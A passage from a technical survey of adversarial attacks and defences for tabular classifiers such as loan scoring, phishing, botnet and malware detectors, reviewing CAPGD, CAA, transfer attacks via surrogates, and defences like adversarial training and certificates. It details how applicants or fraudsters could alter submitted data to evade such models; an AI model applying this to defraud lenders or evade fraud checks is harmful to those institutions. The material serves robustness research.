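| $49,500 | $12,000 | 0.1 | approves | rejects |
| $48,000 | $9,000 | 0.1 | approves | rejects |
| $51,000 | $12,000 | 0.4 | approves | approves |

The first version fails because the surrogate's boundary is $1,000 below the lender's. An attacker can guard against this by going well past the surrogate's boundary, as in the third version, but that uses more of the budget.

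The second version fails because the models belong to different families. The linear surrogate lets a smaller loan make up for a lower income. The lender's trees reject every applicant with an income below $50,000, however small the loan, so cutting the loan further would not help.

Training the surrogate on different data can also shift its decision boundary. A surrogate trained on data from a bank with wealthier customers might approve only applicants above $70,000. The attacker would then tell a bigger lie than necessary, or find no row within the budget that the surrogate approves.

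Attackers find it harder to allow for hidden features, which the lender's system adds before running the model. If the lender compares the stated income with a credit bureau's estimate, a higher stated income could lower the score. An attacker using a surrogate without that feature would still conclude that more income always helps.

### CAPGD: following the gradient within the rules

Step 3 needs a strong attack on the surrogate. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* introduces one called CAPGD, which improves on CPGD, the older gradient attack with rule penalties. Both try to maximise

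$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \ell(f(x'), y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x'),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's classification loss and each penalty measures how badly the row breaks one rule. From the current row $x_k$, CAPGD computes

$$z_{k+1} = P\bigl(x_k + \eta_k \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_k)\bigr),$$

$$x_{k+1} = R\Bigl(P\bigl(x_k + \alpha\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + (1-\alpha)(x_k - x_{k-1})\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The first line takes a step of size $\eta_k$ along the gradient, and $P$ pulls the result back within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. The second line combines this step, weighted by $\alpha = 0.75$, with the previous one, weighted by $1 - \alpha = 0.25$. Suppose the previous step raised income by 0.2 standard deviations. If the gradient step would raise it by another 0.4, the new step is 0.35. If the gradient step would lower it by 0.4, the new step is only −0.25, so a single change of direction has less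 effect.

$R$ repairs only violations of rules that give one feature as a formula of others, such as the instalment rule. The penalties handle inequalities. A repaired row can end up slightly outside the budget, and the next iteration brings it back within the budget.

The step size adapts to progress. It starts at $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole allowed region. With the default ten iterations, the published formula puts checkpoints at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. CAPGD halves the step at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

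- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased $\mathcal{L}$.
- The best value of $\mathcal{L}$ has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget. The random start reduces the risk of getting stuck among invalid rows.

CPGD instead shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule. With ten iterations, the published formula makes each step a tenth of the one before, starting at $\varepsilon/10$. If the steps have exactly those lengths, they add up to at most

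$$\varepsilon\,(0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + \dots) = \varepsilon/9,$$

so CPGD could never use more than a ninth of its budget.

This may explain the largest improvement that *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports. On phishing data, the TabTransformer network correctly classified 93.6% of the rows before they were attacked, 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD, a difference of 81 percentage points between the two attacks. But in the 2023 paper by Simonetto and colleagues, accuracy on what appears to be the same network was only 21.8% under CPGD and 19.3% under CAPGD. On one of the loan networks in that paper, CPGD was far stronger than CAPGD, reducing accuracy to 1.9% compared with 26.5%. CPGD was presumably run differently in the two papers, although both describe the same schedule for it. The 81 points are therefore poor evidence of how much the new components add.

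Removing one component at a time gives better evidence. Without the adaptive step size, an intensive-care network's accuracy under attack rose from 10.2% to 42.3%. Without the repair, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4% on a loan network but hardly changed on the phishing and intensive-care data. The repair, $R$, restores several formulas in the loan data but does not act on inequalities and if-then conditions, which make up the phishing rules.

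### CAA: the gradient first, then the search

CAA runs CAPGD on every row, then runs MOEVA, the genetic search from the previous section, only on the rows where CAPGD fails. As with MOEVA alone, only valid rows within the budget count as successes.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* tested it on five types of neural network, with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. For some of these networks, the table shows the robust accuracy, which is the share of rows still classified correctly under each attack. TabNet, STG and VIME are other network designs.

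| Data and network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Time, MOEVA | Time, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 75 s | 17 s |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 124 s | 83 s |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 60 s | 57 s |
| Intensive care, TabTransformer | 75.5% | 48.0% | 59.2% | 45.9% | 65 s | 49 s |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 107 s | 116 s |
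| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 157 s | 182 s |

The two stages complement each other. Over all the experiments, CAPGD fooled a network on 477 rows where the search attacks failed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 rows where CAPGD and the other search attack failed. CAPGD took one to nine seconds, so running it first usually saves time. On the botnet data, CAPGD never succeeded, and CAA took slightly longer than MOEVA alone.

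These results come from an attack with full access to each network's gradients and scores, and the paper reports no test of rows prepared on one network against another. A robust accuracy of 8.9% suggests that an attacker could fool a similar surrogate on almost every row, but it does not measure how many of those rows would fool a different model.

A transfer attacker also avoids the target's rate limits and fees during the MOEVA stage, because all 10,000 queries per row go to the surrogate.

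### Ten levels of knowledge

Simonetto and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge helps, using three networks (TabTransformer, VIME and RLN) and the phishing, loan and botnet data. The table lists their ten scenarios.

| Scenarios | Access to the target | Data the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | full | the whole training set |
| B1, B2 | queries | the whole training set |
| C1, C2 | none | the whole training set |
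| D1, D2 | none | 10% of the training set |
| E1, E2 | none | separate data from the same distribution |

The attacker knows the rules in the scenarios ending in 1 but not in those ending in 2. In C, D and E, the surrogate and the target were both neural networks but always had different architectures.

With ordinary training, the phishing and loan models were vulnerable to transfer attacks even in scenario E1, where the attacker has none of the rows used to train the target. This scenario still favors the attacker, because the attacker's data come from the same distribution as the target's. Real banks differ in their customers and often in the columns they collect, so an attack on one bank using another bank's data would probably work less well.

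On the botnet data, no transfer attack succeeded, even when the attacker had the whole training set, but not all the models were robust. Raising MOEVA's budget from 10,000 to 40,000 queries per row reduced RLN's accuracy from 94.0% to 1.0% and VIME's from 40.8% to 1.3%. Only TabTransformer's accuracy stayed constant, at 95.3%.

Part of the reason may be that the attacker had few successful rows to transfer. When VIME was the target, the surrogates were RLN and TabTransformer. At the default settings, CAA fooled RLN on only about 4% of rows and TabTransformer on none. This explanation assumes that Simonetto and colleagues transferred rows from CAA at these settings. A longer search on RLN would probably have found many more rows without querying the target, but it is unknown whether those rows would have fooled VIME.

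How much an attacker gains from knowing the rules depends on the data. The next table compares the model's accuracy after full-access attacks when CAA used the rules and when it ignored them. Invalid rows count as failed attacks in both cases.

| Data | Network | No attack | CAA with rules | CAA without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Phishing | RLN | 94.4% | 12.3% | 22.4% |
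| Phishing | VIME | 92.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Loans | TabTransformer | 70.6% | 13.5% | 67.1% |
| Loans | RLN | 68.1% | 0.1% | 54.2% |
| Loans | VIME | 66.6% | 6.6% | 65.5% |
| Botnet | VIME | 95.1% | 40.8% | 95.0% |

This fits the form of the rules, because an attack breaks the loan equations far more easily than the looser phishing rules.

How much an attack suffers from ignoring the rules also depends on the type of attack. Against RLN on the phishing data, ignoring them raised the model's accuracy under MOEVA from 23.6% to 24.3%, but under CPGD from 21.7% to 90.4%. Without the rules, CPGD also did worse with a larger perturbation budget, leaving accuracy at 74.2% with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and 90.4% with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, presumably because larger changes broke more rules.

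Simonetto and colleagues conclude that an attacker "absolutely needs domain knowledge". In their transfer tests on the loan data, every attack without the rules failed. The phishing results under full access show that domain knowledge isn't always necessary. The conclusion also concerns attackers who know nothing about the rules, but a loan applicant can learn the most important rule by looking up the instalment formula.

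The paper also names TabTransformer as the architecture that best resists transfer, based on adversarially trained models for the loan data. On the phishing data, however, TabTransformer was the easiest of the three to fool by transfer, according to the appendix. No architecture was consistently the best surrogate either.

### Choosing which features to change

Simonetto and colleagues transferred rows between neural networks. Itzhakev and colleagues tested the harder transfer from a neural network to trees, on the same Twitter, intensive-care and video data as their query attacks. Their transfer attack changes only a few features at a time:

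1. Pick two mutable features, and for each add the feature most strongly correlated with it.
2. Adjust the picked features to push the surrogate towards the wrong class, while keeping the changes small.
3. Repair ranges, allowed values, immutable features and dependent features.
4. If the surrogate still classifies the row correctly, pick two more features with their partners and repeat.

In one version, the attacker picks the features at random. In the other four, the attacker trains one of the four kinds of tree model on the surrogate's data and starts with the features that model ranks as most important.

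In the following table, success means the row fooled both the surrogate and the target. The ranges cover the four target models and, in the last column, also the four importance rankings.

| Dataset | Surrogate fooled | Success, random features | Success, important features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate (Twitter users) | 98.9% | 2.7–13.7% | 20.3–85.7% |
| ICU (intensive-care patients) | 87.4–88.6% | 8.2–21.4% | 16.1–48.9% |
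| VideoTQ (video transmissions) | 67.6% | 49.8–50.1% | 49.5–50.6% |

On the Twitter data, both ways of choosing features produced rows that fooled the surrogate equally often, but the rows built from important features were far more likely to fool the target. This is probably because a neural network responds a little to almost every feature, while a tree ignores any feature it does not split on, so changing only features that the trees ignore can affect the network without changing the trees' prediction. With an importance ranking from any tree model, the attacker can choose features that other tree models probably use too.

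The attacker doesn't need to guess which kind of tree model the target is. Against the LightGBM target on the Twitter data, the ranking from a random forest gave 84.1% success, compared with 45.1% for the ranking from a LightGBM model. The random forest's ranking also worked best against the other three targets on these data.

The video results look different because the attacker can change only nine features. The attack selects up to four per round, so it soon reaches all of them, and the order in which it selects them makes little difference. Against the random forest, all five versions succeeded on 50.0% of rows, as HopSkipJump did, so they too may have worked on only one of the two classes. If so, an attacker who wants a low-resolution transmission to pass as high-resolution would always succeed or always fail, depending on which class that was.

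Each successful attack on a Twitter row changed about seven features, or roughly two rounds of four, so the attacker has few values to falsify.

Preparing attacks on a surrogate is also quick, because the attacker trains the surrogate only once. Itzhakev and colleagues report about 240 seconds to train the models, then 0.08 seconds to alter each row and 3 seconds to query the target. The query attacks took an average of 518 seconds per row. At those speeds, a thousand rows would take about 55 minutes by transfer and six days by queries.

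A 20% success rate could be enough for a fraudster with hundreds of stolen cards, since each payment is a new attempt, but not for a borrower with only one application.

The weakest part of the threat model is its assumption that the attacker can train the surrogate on as many rows as the target had, from the same distribution and with the same features in the same order. On the Twitter data, the surrogate was trained on 3,320 rows and was 95% accurate, better than any of the targets. A network operator's competitor might have comparable records, but few outsiders have tens of thousands of intensive-care records in the hospital's own format. The study doesn't test smaller or different surrogate datasets, so its success rates probably overstate what an ordinary outsider would achieve.

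### Foundation models for tables

A tabular foundation model is pretrained at large scale and does not need training for each new table. The user supplies some labelled rows, called the context, and the row to classify, and the model predicts the class from both. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Nassiri, Challa and colleagues attacked two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, and compared them with XGBoost. Djilani and colleagues had already studied attacks in 2025 that, like these, alter the test rows and leave the context unchanged.

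The test used two network-traffic datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, where the task is to separate harmless traffic from attacks. Each run had 2,000 labelled rows as context or training data and 1,000 test rows. For each target, Nassiri and colleagues trained a small neural network, the surrogate, to imitate the target's probabilities. They then altered rows by following the surrogate's gradient for 50 steps and submitted them to the target. The attacker therefore needs score access to build the surrogate, whereas the surrogate in Itzhakev and colleagues' transfer attacks learned from labelled data.

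The surrogate agreed with the target on about 98% to 99% of unaltered rows. Nassiri and colleagues call this agreement fidelity and treat it as a sign that the surrogate is a good match. It is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models were very accurate on these datasets. Two models that are each right on 99% of rows can disagree on at most 2%, even if they rely on different features. Fidelity on altered rows would be better evidence of whether attacks transfer.

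To distinguish the effect of aiming the attack from the models' general fragility, they also added random noise to the same rows. The attack could change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ standard deviations, and the noise changed each by a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ standard deviations. The table shows how many percentage points higher the attack's success rate was than the noise's. It lists the largest difference for TabPFN-2.5 and XGBoost, and the differences at the smallest and largest budgets for TabICL.

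| Target | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 54.3 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ |
| TabICL | 35.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 0.6 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 0.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 51.4 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
| XGBoost | 38.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 52.0 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |

XGBoost was about as vulnerable as the foundation models, although it has no gradients of its own. On CIC-IDS2017, the attack had a high success rate against TabICL at the largest budget, but random noise did almost as well, so the surrogate's gradient contributed very little.

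The noise was a somewhat weak baseline, however. If the attack moves every feature to its limit, its $L_2$ distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ features. Random values between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ give a typical distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$, so the attack changes the row about 1.7 times as much, which may explain some of its advantage. Noise that moves each feature by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down at random, would have been a fairer comparison.

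The attack also ignores almost all rules. It keeps each value within the range observed in the attacked rows, but it can change any feature and enforces no types or relations, so it can turn a packet count into a fraction or raise an average above the corresponding maximum. The paper therefore describes its results as a vulnerability of the model and does not claim that an attacker could generate the altered traffic. No transfer attack succeeded on Simonetto and colleagues' botnet data, which also describe network traffic but come with 360 relation rules.

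## Defences applied during training

A lender cannot stop an outsider from building a surrogate, but it can train its own model so that fewer altered rows fool it. The usual method is adversarial training. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels of the altered rows. In symbols, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\Bigr],$$

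where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss and $A(x)$ is again the set of rows that the attacker may submit in place of $x$. The inner maximum is the attacker's best row against the current model, and the outer minimum is the developer's response. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) traces this formulation to Madry and colleagues. In practice, training repeats four steps:

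1. Take a batch of training rows.
2. Attack the current model to find a row with a high loss for each of them.
3. Update the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered rows.
4. Attack the updated model afresh, since the old altered rows may no longer fool it.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that adversarial training takes 8 to 10 times the computation of ordinary training. Adversarial retraining, a variant that needs less computation, attacks the finished model once, adds the altered rows to the data and trains again. It also works for decision trees. Both methods assume that the label $y$ still fits the altered row, which is a safe assumption for a forged payment but not for an applicant who has really lost a job.

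The set $A(x)$ used in training determines which attacks the model learns to resist. Suppose a lender uses a linear score and all its loans have the same term and rate, so the loan amount and the instalment rise and fall together by the same number of standard deviations. The score has a weight of −0.6 on the amount and +0.5 on the instalment, and the attacker may move each by up to 0.5 standard deviations. An unrestricted attack can lower the amount and raise the instalment, which increases the score by $0.5 \times (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55$. In a valid row both must move in the same direction, so the score can increase by at most $0.5 \times \lvert -0.6 + 0.5 \rvert = 0.05$. Training on the unrestricted attack therefore prepares the model for a change eleven times as large as any real borrower could cause, and may reduce its accuracy.

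The unrestricted set contains every valid row within the same perturbation budget, so a model that withstands all of it also withstands the valid rows. Training on impossible rows might therefore substitute for training with an attack that satisfies the constraints, and require less computation.

### Training on impossible rows

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this idea on botnets, malware and text. In each domain, they trained one model on examples from an unrealistic attack and another on examples from a realistic one, then ran the realistic attack against both. The botnet data cover Neris, Rbot and Virut, and the realistic attack on them is FENCE, which keeps related features consistent. For malware, the realistic attack is AIMED, which edits the program file itself and runs it in a sandbox to check that it still works. The unrealistic attack in both domains is PGD, the standard gradient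 attack from image research. For text, the realistic attack swaps in synonyms and the unrealistic one misspells words.

| Task | No defence | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

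The figures are robust accuracy under the realistic attack. For botnet traffic, training on PGD rows protected the network as well as training on FENCE rows, even though none of the PGD rows satisfied the rules. Training on PGD rows also reduced performance on unaltered traffic by less. On Virut, the AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random botnet row above a random harmless one) fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD and to 71.9% with FENCE.

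Retraining on rows generated by PGD or by MOEVA, the genetic search, did not make the malware model more robust. All of MOEVA's rows satisfied the stated rules, but retraining on them left robust accuracy at 75.8%. Generating 6,000 altered rows instead of 1,500 made no difference. PGD is still tempting because it takes 0.002 seconds per malware row, while AIMED takes 45 seconds.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to how far, and in what direction, each attack moved the rows. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE moved rows in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction), and both changed the same feature most, the bytes sent from port 443. In the malware data, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39, and AIMED moved the rows much farther. The unrestricted set contains the valid rows only if both have the same budget,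 and AIMED's files were far outside the region that PGD explored. The malware model was also a random forest, so the PGD rows were generated using a separate neural network and may not have fooled the forest.

The botnet-detection network's perfect score against FENCE does not show that it would withstand a genetic search, because PGD and FENCE both follow gradients. MOEVA, a genetic search, has broken a botnet-detection network on which a gradient attack failed completely.

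### Five architectures on five datasets

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) made the broadest comparison of defences. They trained five types of neural network on five datasets, with and without adversarial training, and attacked the networks with CAA, which runs the gradient attack and then MOEVA. The table gives robust accuracy without and then with adversarial training.

| Network | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care | Botnet | Malware |
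|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9 → 70.3% | 8.9 → 56.7% | 45.9 → 65.1% | 95.3 → 95.3% | 94 → 95% |
| RLN | 0.0 → 63.0% | 10.8 → 56.2% | 60.9 → 66.6% | 94.1 → 97.1% | 94 → 96% |
| VIME | 2.4 → 10.4% | 49.5 → 69.8% | 50.3 → 52.1% | 40.8 → 94.0% | 95 → 92% |
| STG | 53.6 → 12.1% | 58.0 → 90.0% | 63.8 → 45.2% | 95.3 → 95.1% | 93 → 93% |
| TabNet | 0.4 → 0.0% | 11.0 → 91.8% | 5.3 → 58.4% | 0.0 → 0.2% | 97 → 99% |

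The paper's text claims that adversarial training helps in all cases, but STG lost 41 points on the loan data and 19 on the intensive-care data. (The main table gives STG 50.3% on intensive care before adversarial training. The appendix gives 63.8%, which fits a later rerun better.)

These figures are from 2024. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked adversarially trained networks from TabularBench again and got similar results. TabTransformer kept 69.9% on loans and 52.9% on phishing, and STG kept 13.4% on loans. Since they reused the benchmark's models, this confirms the measurements but doesn't show that retraining the models would give the same results.

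All these percentages are for one critical class per dataset, such as phishing addresses or loans that went bad. Robust accuracy here is the share of that class that the model still flags under attack. A model that flags everything would score 100%, so the figures mean little without the false-alarm rate.

On the phishing data, adversarial training raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy by 48 points and lowered its accuracy on unaltered addresses only from 94.0% to 93.1%. On the loan data, robust accuracy rose by 62 points, but the benchmark's precision and recall imply that the share of good borrowers the model refused also rose, from about 38% to 45%.

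TabNet's 91.8% on phishing is much less impressive, because the same calculation shows that the adversarially trained network flags about 59% of legitimate addresses. On the intensive-care data, it predicts death for about 98% of the patients who survived. On the loan data, it instead approves everyone, so it catches no bad loans and its robust accuracy is zero. Its overall accuracy there is still 80%, because 80% of the borrowers repaid. Its AUC is 0.656, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, so it still tends to rank risky borrowers above safe ones, and a different threshold might make it partly usable.

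### Adding synthetic rows

Simonetto and colleagues also tried six ways of adding synthetic training rows. Five use generative models (WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE), which learn the distribution of the data and draw new rows from it. The sixth, Cutmix, combines two rows of the same class, taking half of the features from each. Every training batch contained as many synthetic rows as real ones, and adversarial training applied the attack to half of the real rows and half of the synthetic rows.

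The synthetic rows made a large difference to VIME on the loan data. All the networks in this table had adversarial training.

| Synthetic rows | Bad loans caught, no attack | Bad loans caught under attack | Overall accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.5% | 10.4% | 65.1% |
| CTGAN | 78.9% | 76.8% | 53.5% |
| TVAE | 67.8% | 66.1% | 62.8% |
| TableGAN | 56.3% | 53.7% | 67.7% |
| GOGGLE | 56.8% | 53.2% | 68.5% |
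| WGAN | 61.7% | 53.0% | 66.0% |
| Cutmix | 57.0% | 52.9% | 68.2% |

The model trained with synthetic rows from CTGAN has the highest robust accuracy, but mainly because it rejects more applicants of every kind. The model trained with TVAE rows is the better result. It caught slightly more bad loans than the model trained without synthetic rows and still caught almost all of them under attack, though its overall accuracy was about two points lower.

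No method improved robust accuracy in every case. GOGGLE reduced RLN's robust accuracy on loans from 63.0% to 32.0%. On phishing, CTGAN raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 56.7% to 66.0%, but Cutmix lowered it to 40.3%. Cutmix was still the best choice in 7 of the 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, more often than some far more complex generators. This is surprising because Cutmix can pair one borrower's loan amount with another borrower's instalment.

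Some combinations produced models that had excellent robust accuracy but were useless. With CTGAN rows and no adversarial training, TabTransformer had a robust accuracy of 94.4% on the botnet data but an overall accuracy of 4.4%, because it flagged nearly all traffic as botnet traffic.

### Robust malware detectors or a weak attack?

Every network in the benchmark scored at least 92% on the malware data, with or without a defence. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust and leave them out of their study of synthetic rows. However, there are good reasons to suspect that the scores were high because the attack was weak.

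The attack could change each row by an $L_2$ distance of at most 0.5. Many of the features are 0 or 1, recording whether a program imports a particular function. If the distance is measured on features scaled from 0 to 1, adding a single import changes the row by 1, which exceeds the limit. The search was also short, since MOEVA's default of 10,000 queries per row is less than the 24,222 features in a malware row. Four times as many queries broke a botnet-detection network that had looked robust at the default settings.

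AIMED also shows that an attacker can do more by editing real files. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that its edited programs evaded an undefended random forest about 24% of the time. Simonetto and colleagues took their malware dataset from that study, but the forest is a different model, so the result does not prove that the networks would fail too. The benchmark's scores show only that its default attack finds almost no successful evasions within a small distance.

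### Training against affordable changes

In adversarial training, the budget decides which rows the model sees. Kireev and colleagues set it in money, following their cost model from the section on coherence. With $\mathcal{F}(x)$ for the rows the attacker can produce, $c$ for cost, $g$ for gain and $\tau$ for the smallest profit that interests the attacker, the utility-aware version of the training problem is

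$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\substack{x' \in \mathcal{F}(x) \\ c(x,x') \le g(x) - \tau}} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\Bigr].$$

Each row $x$ gets its own budget, $g(x) - \tau$. If the budget is negative, no attack is worthwhile and the model trains on the original row. The cost-bounded version uses the same fixed budget for every row.

Take the invented payments from that section. With a fixed attack budget of $10, training never includes the $2,000 payment made with a new $20 card. If the attacker must instead make a profit of at least $50, the $2,000 payment gets a budget of $1,950, and the $15 and $40 payments get none. The model therefore learns to resist changes to the payments on which evasion would cost the bank most.

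Kireev and colleagues evaluated both versions on three datasets. Training against the utility-aware attacker also protected the models against cost-bounded attackers, but training against a cost-bounded attacker was a poor defence against the utility-aware one in some scenarios. This is probably because a large budget on valuable rows allows all the cheap changes as well as the expensive ones.

### Features that add rules

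*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* proposes a defence in which the developer adds new features computed from existing ones. An altered row must then satisfy additional rules, which are designed to be hard to meet. The paper reports that this works about as well as adversarial retraining.

For example, a lender could add a column $e$ that is 1 if exactly one of these is true: the income is at least $50,000, or the loan is at least $15,000. The applicant with an income of $48,000 and a loan of $12,000 has $e = 0$. If an attack raises the income to $51,000, $e$ must change to 1. An attacker who fills in every column but doesn't know the rule leaves $e$ at 0, and the lender's software can reject the row.

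Once the attacker learns the formula, this advantage disappears, because recomputing $e$ takes one line of code. If the lender computes the column itself, the attacker doesn't even need the formula. The lender's system is then a model of the original columns,

$$F(x) = f(x, e(x)),$$

and a query attack on $F$ works as it would on any other model. The new column still hampers gradient attacks, because $e$ is flat on both sides of each threshold, but as with trees, this doesn't stop query or transfer attacks.

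CAA's poor results on loan networks when it lacked the rules suggest that a secret rule can protect a model well while it stays secret. A test of this defence therefore has to use an adaptive attack that is given the added formulas, so that any remaining robustness comes from the retrained model rather than from secrecy.

### A certificate for two decision stumps

None of these defences guarantees robustness, since a failed attack may have missed a row that would change the prediction. A certificate is a proof that no row in a stated set changes the prediction. For simple tree models, the proof is a short calculation.

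Each tree in the two-tree lender is a decision stump, meaning it has a single split. The income stump $s_1$ contributes −0.6 if income is below $50,000 and +0.2 otherwise. The loan stump $s_2$ contributes +0.3 if the loan is below $15,000 and −0.5 otherwise. The lender approves an applicant if the sum is at least zero, so it rejects the original applicant, whose sum is −0.3.

Suppose the applicant can state any income from $45,000 to $49,500 and ask for any loan from $8,000 to $16,000. These two ranges form a box. The highest sum in the box is

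$$\max s_1 + \max s_2 = -0.6 + 0.3 = -0.3,$$

so the lender rejects every row in it, whatever attack the applicant uses. If the income range extends to $51,000, the highest sum becomes 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. An income of $50,000 with a loan of $12,000 reaches it, so this row is adversarial and no certificate exists.

The calculation is exact because the stumps use different features, so one row can reach both maxima. When several stumps use the same feature, the defender first adds them up into one step function $F_j$ for that feature. Then

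$$\max_{x' \in B} F(x') = \sum_j \max_{x'_j \in B_j} F_j(x'_j),$$

where $B$ is the box and $B_j$ is its range for feature $j$. This is fast even with thousands of stumps.

Deeper trees are harder to check, because one tree's best leaf may require an income below $50,000 while another's requires an income above it. Adding up the best reachable leaf value from every tree therefore gives only an upper limit on the score. If that limit is negative, the lender rejects every row in the box, but if it is positive, the lender may or may not accept some row. Finding the exact answer is as hard as the NP-complete problem that Kantchelian and colleagues studied.

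A box does not enforce the relations between features, so it contains invalid rows. A certificate is still sound, because a proof for every row in the box also covers the valid ones. But a missing certificate does not prove that a valid adversarial row exists. Suppose another lender offers only 36-month loans at 1% a month and uses two different stumps. One contributes −0.5 for loans below $11,000 and +0.2 otherwise. The other contributes +0.3 for instalments below $350 and −0.4 otherwise. The box covers loans from $10,000 to $14,000 and instalments from $330 to $470.

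| Loan | Instalment | Sum | Can a valid row have both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| below $11,000 | below $350 | −0.2 | yes |
| below $11,000 | $350 or more | −0.9 | yes |
| $11,000 or more | below $350 | +0.5 | no, the instalment is at least $365.36 |
| $11,000 or more | $350 or more | −0.2 | yes |

The maximum over the box is +0.5, so there is no certificate. Yet the lender rejects every valid row, because the only combination it would approve is impossible. A defender who knows the instalment formula could exclude that combination and certify the rest.

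Training can use the same worst-case reasoning. Suppose a stump on stated income would wrongly approve 10 of 100 defaulters, and another 25 have incomes no more than $2,000 below its threshold. A stump on the applicant's credit bureau record would wrongly approve 15. An ordinary tree learner picks income because it makes fewer errors. A robust learner accounts for applicants overstating their income by up to $2,000, so it counts 35 errors for income and picks the credit record.

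A certificate does not cover rows outside the box. If applicants can state any income and nobody checks it, a realistic box must include every income, and this lender cannot certify its rejection of the applicant.

### Defending through the context

Tabular foundation models offer a different place to put a defence, because they classify a row with the help of labelled rows in their context. Djilani and colleagues compared two defences for them. Adversarial fine-tuning updates the model's parameters as in ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial in-context learning (AICL) keeps the parameters fixed and changes the context:

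1. Split the context rows into five parts.
2. Use four parts as the context and attack the rows selected from the fifth.
3. Put the altered rows back into the context with their correct labels.
4. Do the same for the other parts, and repeat for up to 20 rounds.

Every attack starts from the clean version of a row, so changes don't accumulate beyond the budget. The model's context then includes labelled examples of altered rows each time it classifies a new row. The table gives robust accuracy under CAA when the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and context.

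| Model and data | No defence | Fine-tuning on CAA rows | AICL with CAPGD rows | AICL with CAA rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 41.2% |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2% | 31.2% | 25.9% | 69.4% |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8% | 31.1% | 42.5% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, loans | 10.2% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 39.6% |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2% | 22.6% | 31.0% | 75.6% |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5% | 32.2% | 50.3% | 54.7% |

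With CAA rows in the context, AICL clearly beat fine-tuning in all six comparisons. This may be partly because the fine-tuning used a learning rate of one millionth, which keeps the parameters close to their starting values. With the weaker attack CAPGD, AICL did worse than fine-tuning for TabPFNv2 on phishing, although the paper says that AICL wins in all cases.

That line also shows the danger of training and testing with the same weak attack. Under CAPGD, the defended model still detected 94.7% of phishing addresses, up from 47.6% without the defence. Under CAA, it detected 25.9%, hardly more than the undefended model. A developer who tested only with CAPGD would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

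AICL had little effect on unaltered rows, and none of its models collapsed as TabNet and STG did on loans. The best adversarially trained networks still beat it on every dataset, even excluding TabNet's inflated phishing score: TabTransformer on loans (69.9%), STG on phishing (89.8%) and RLN on intensive care (66.6%). Djilani and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the context stops changing, but not that the resulting context is robust.

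### Does the choice of model family help?

Choosing a tree-based model does not reliably protect against these attacks. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, CAA cut the accuracy of an undefended XGBoost model from 67.9% to 10.3% on loans and from 97.4% to 16.3% on phishing. A random forest was more accurate under attack on loans (27.5%) and phishing (48.3%), but less accurate on intensive care (11.0%, against 35.7% for XGBoost).

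Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, make the case for an older family. A kernel machine scores a new row by its similarity to the training rows,

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i),$$

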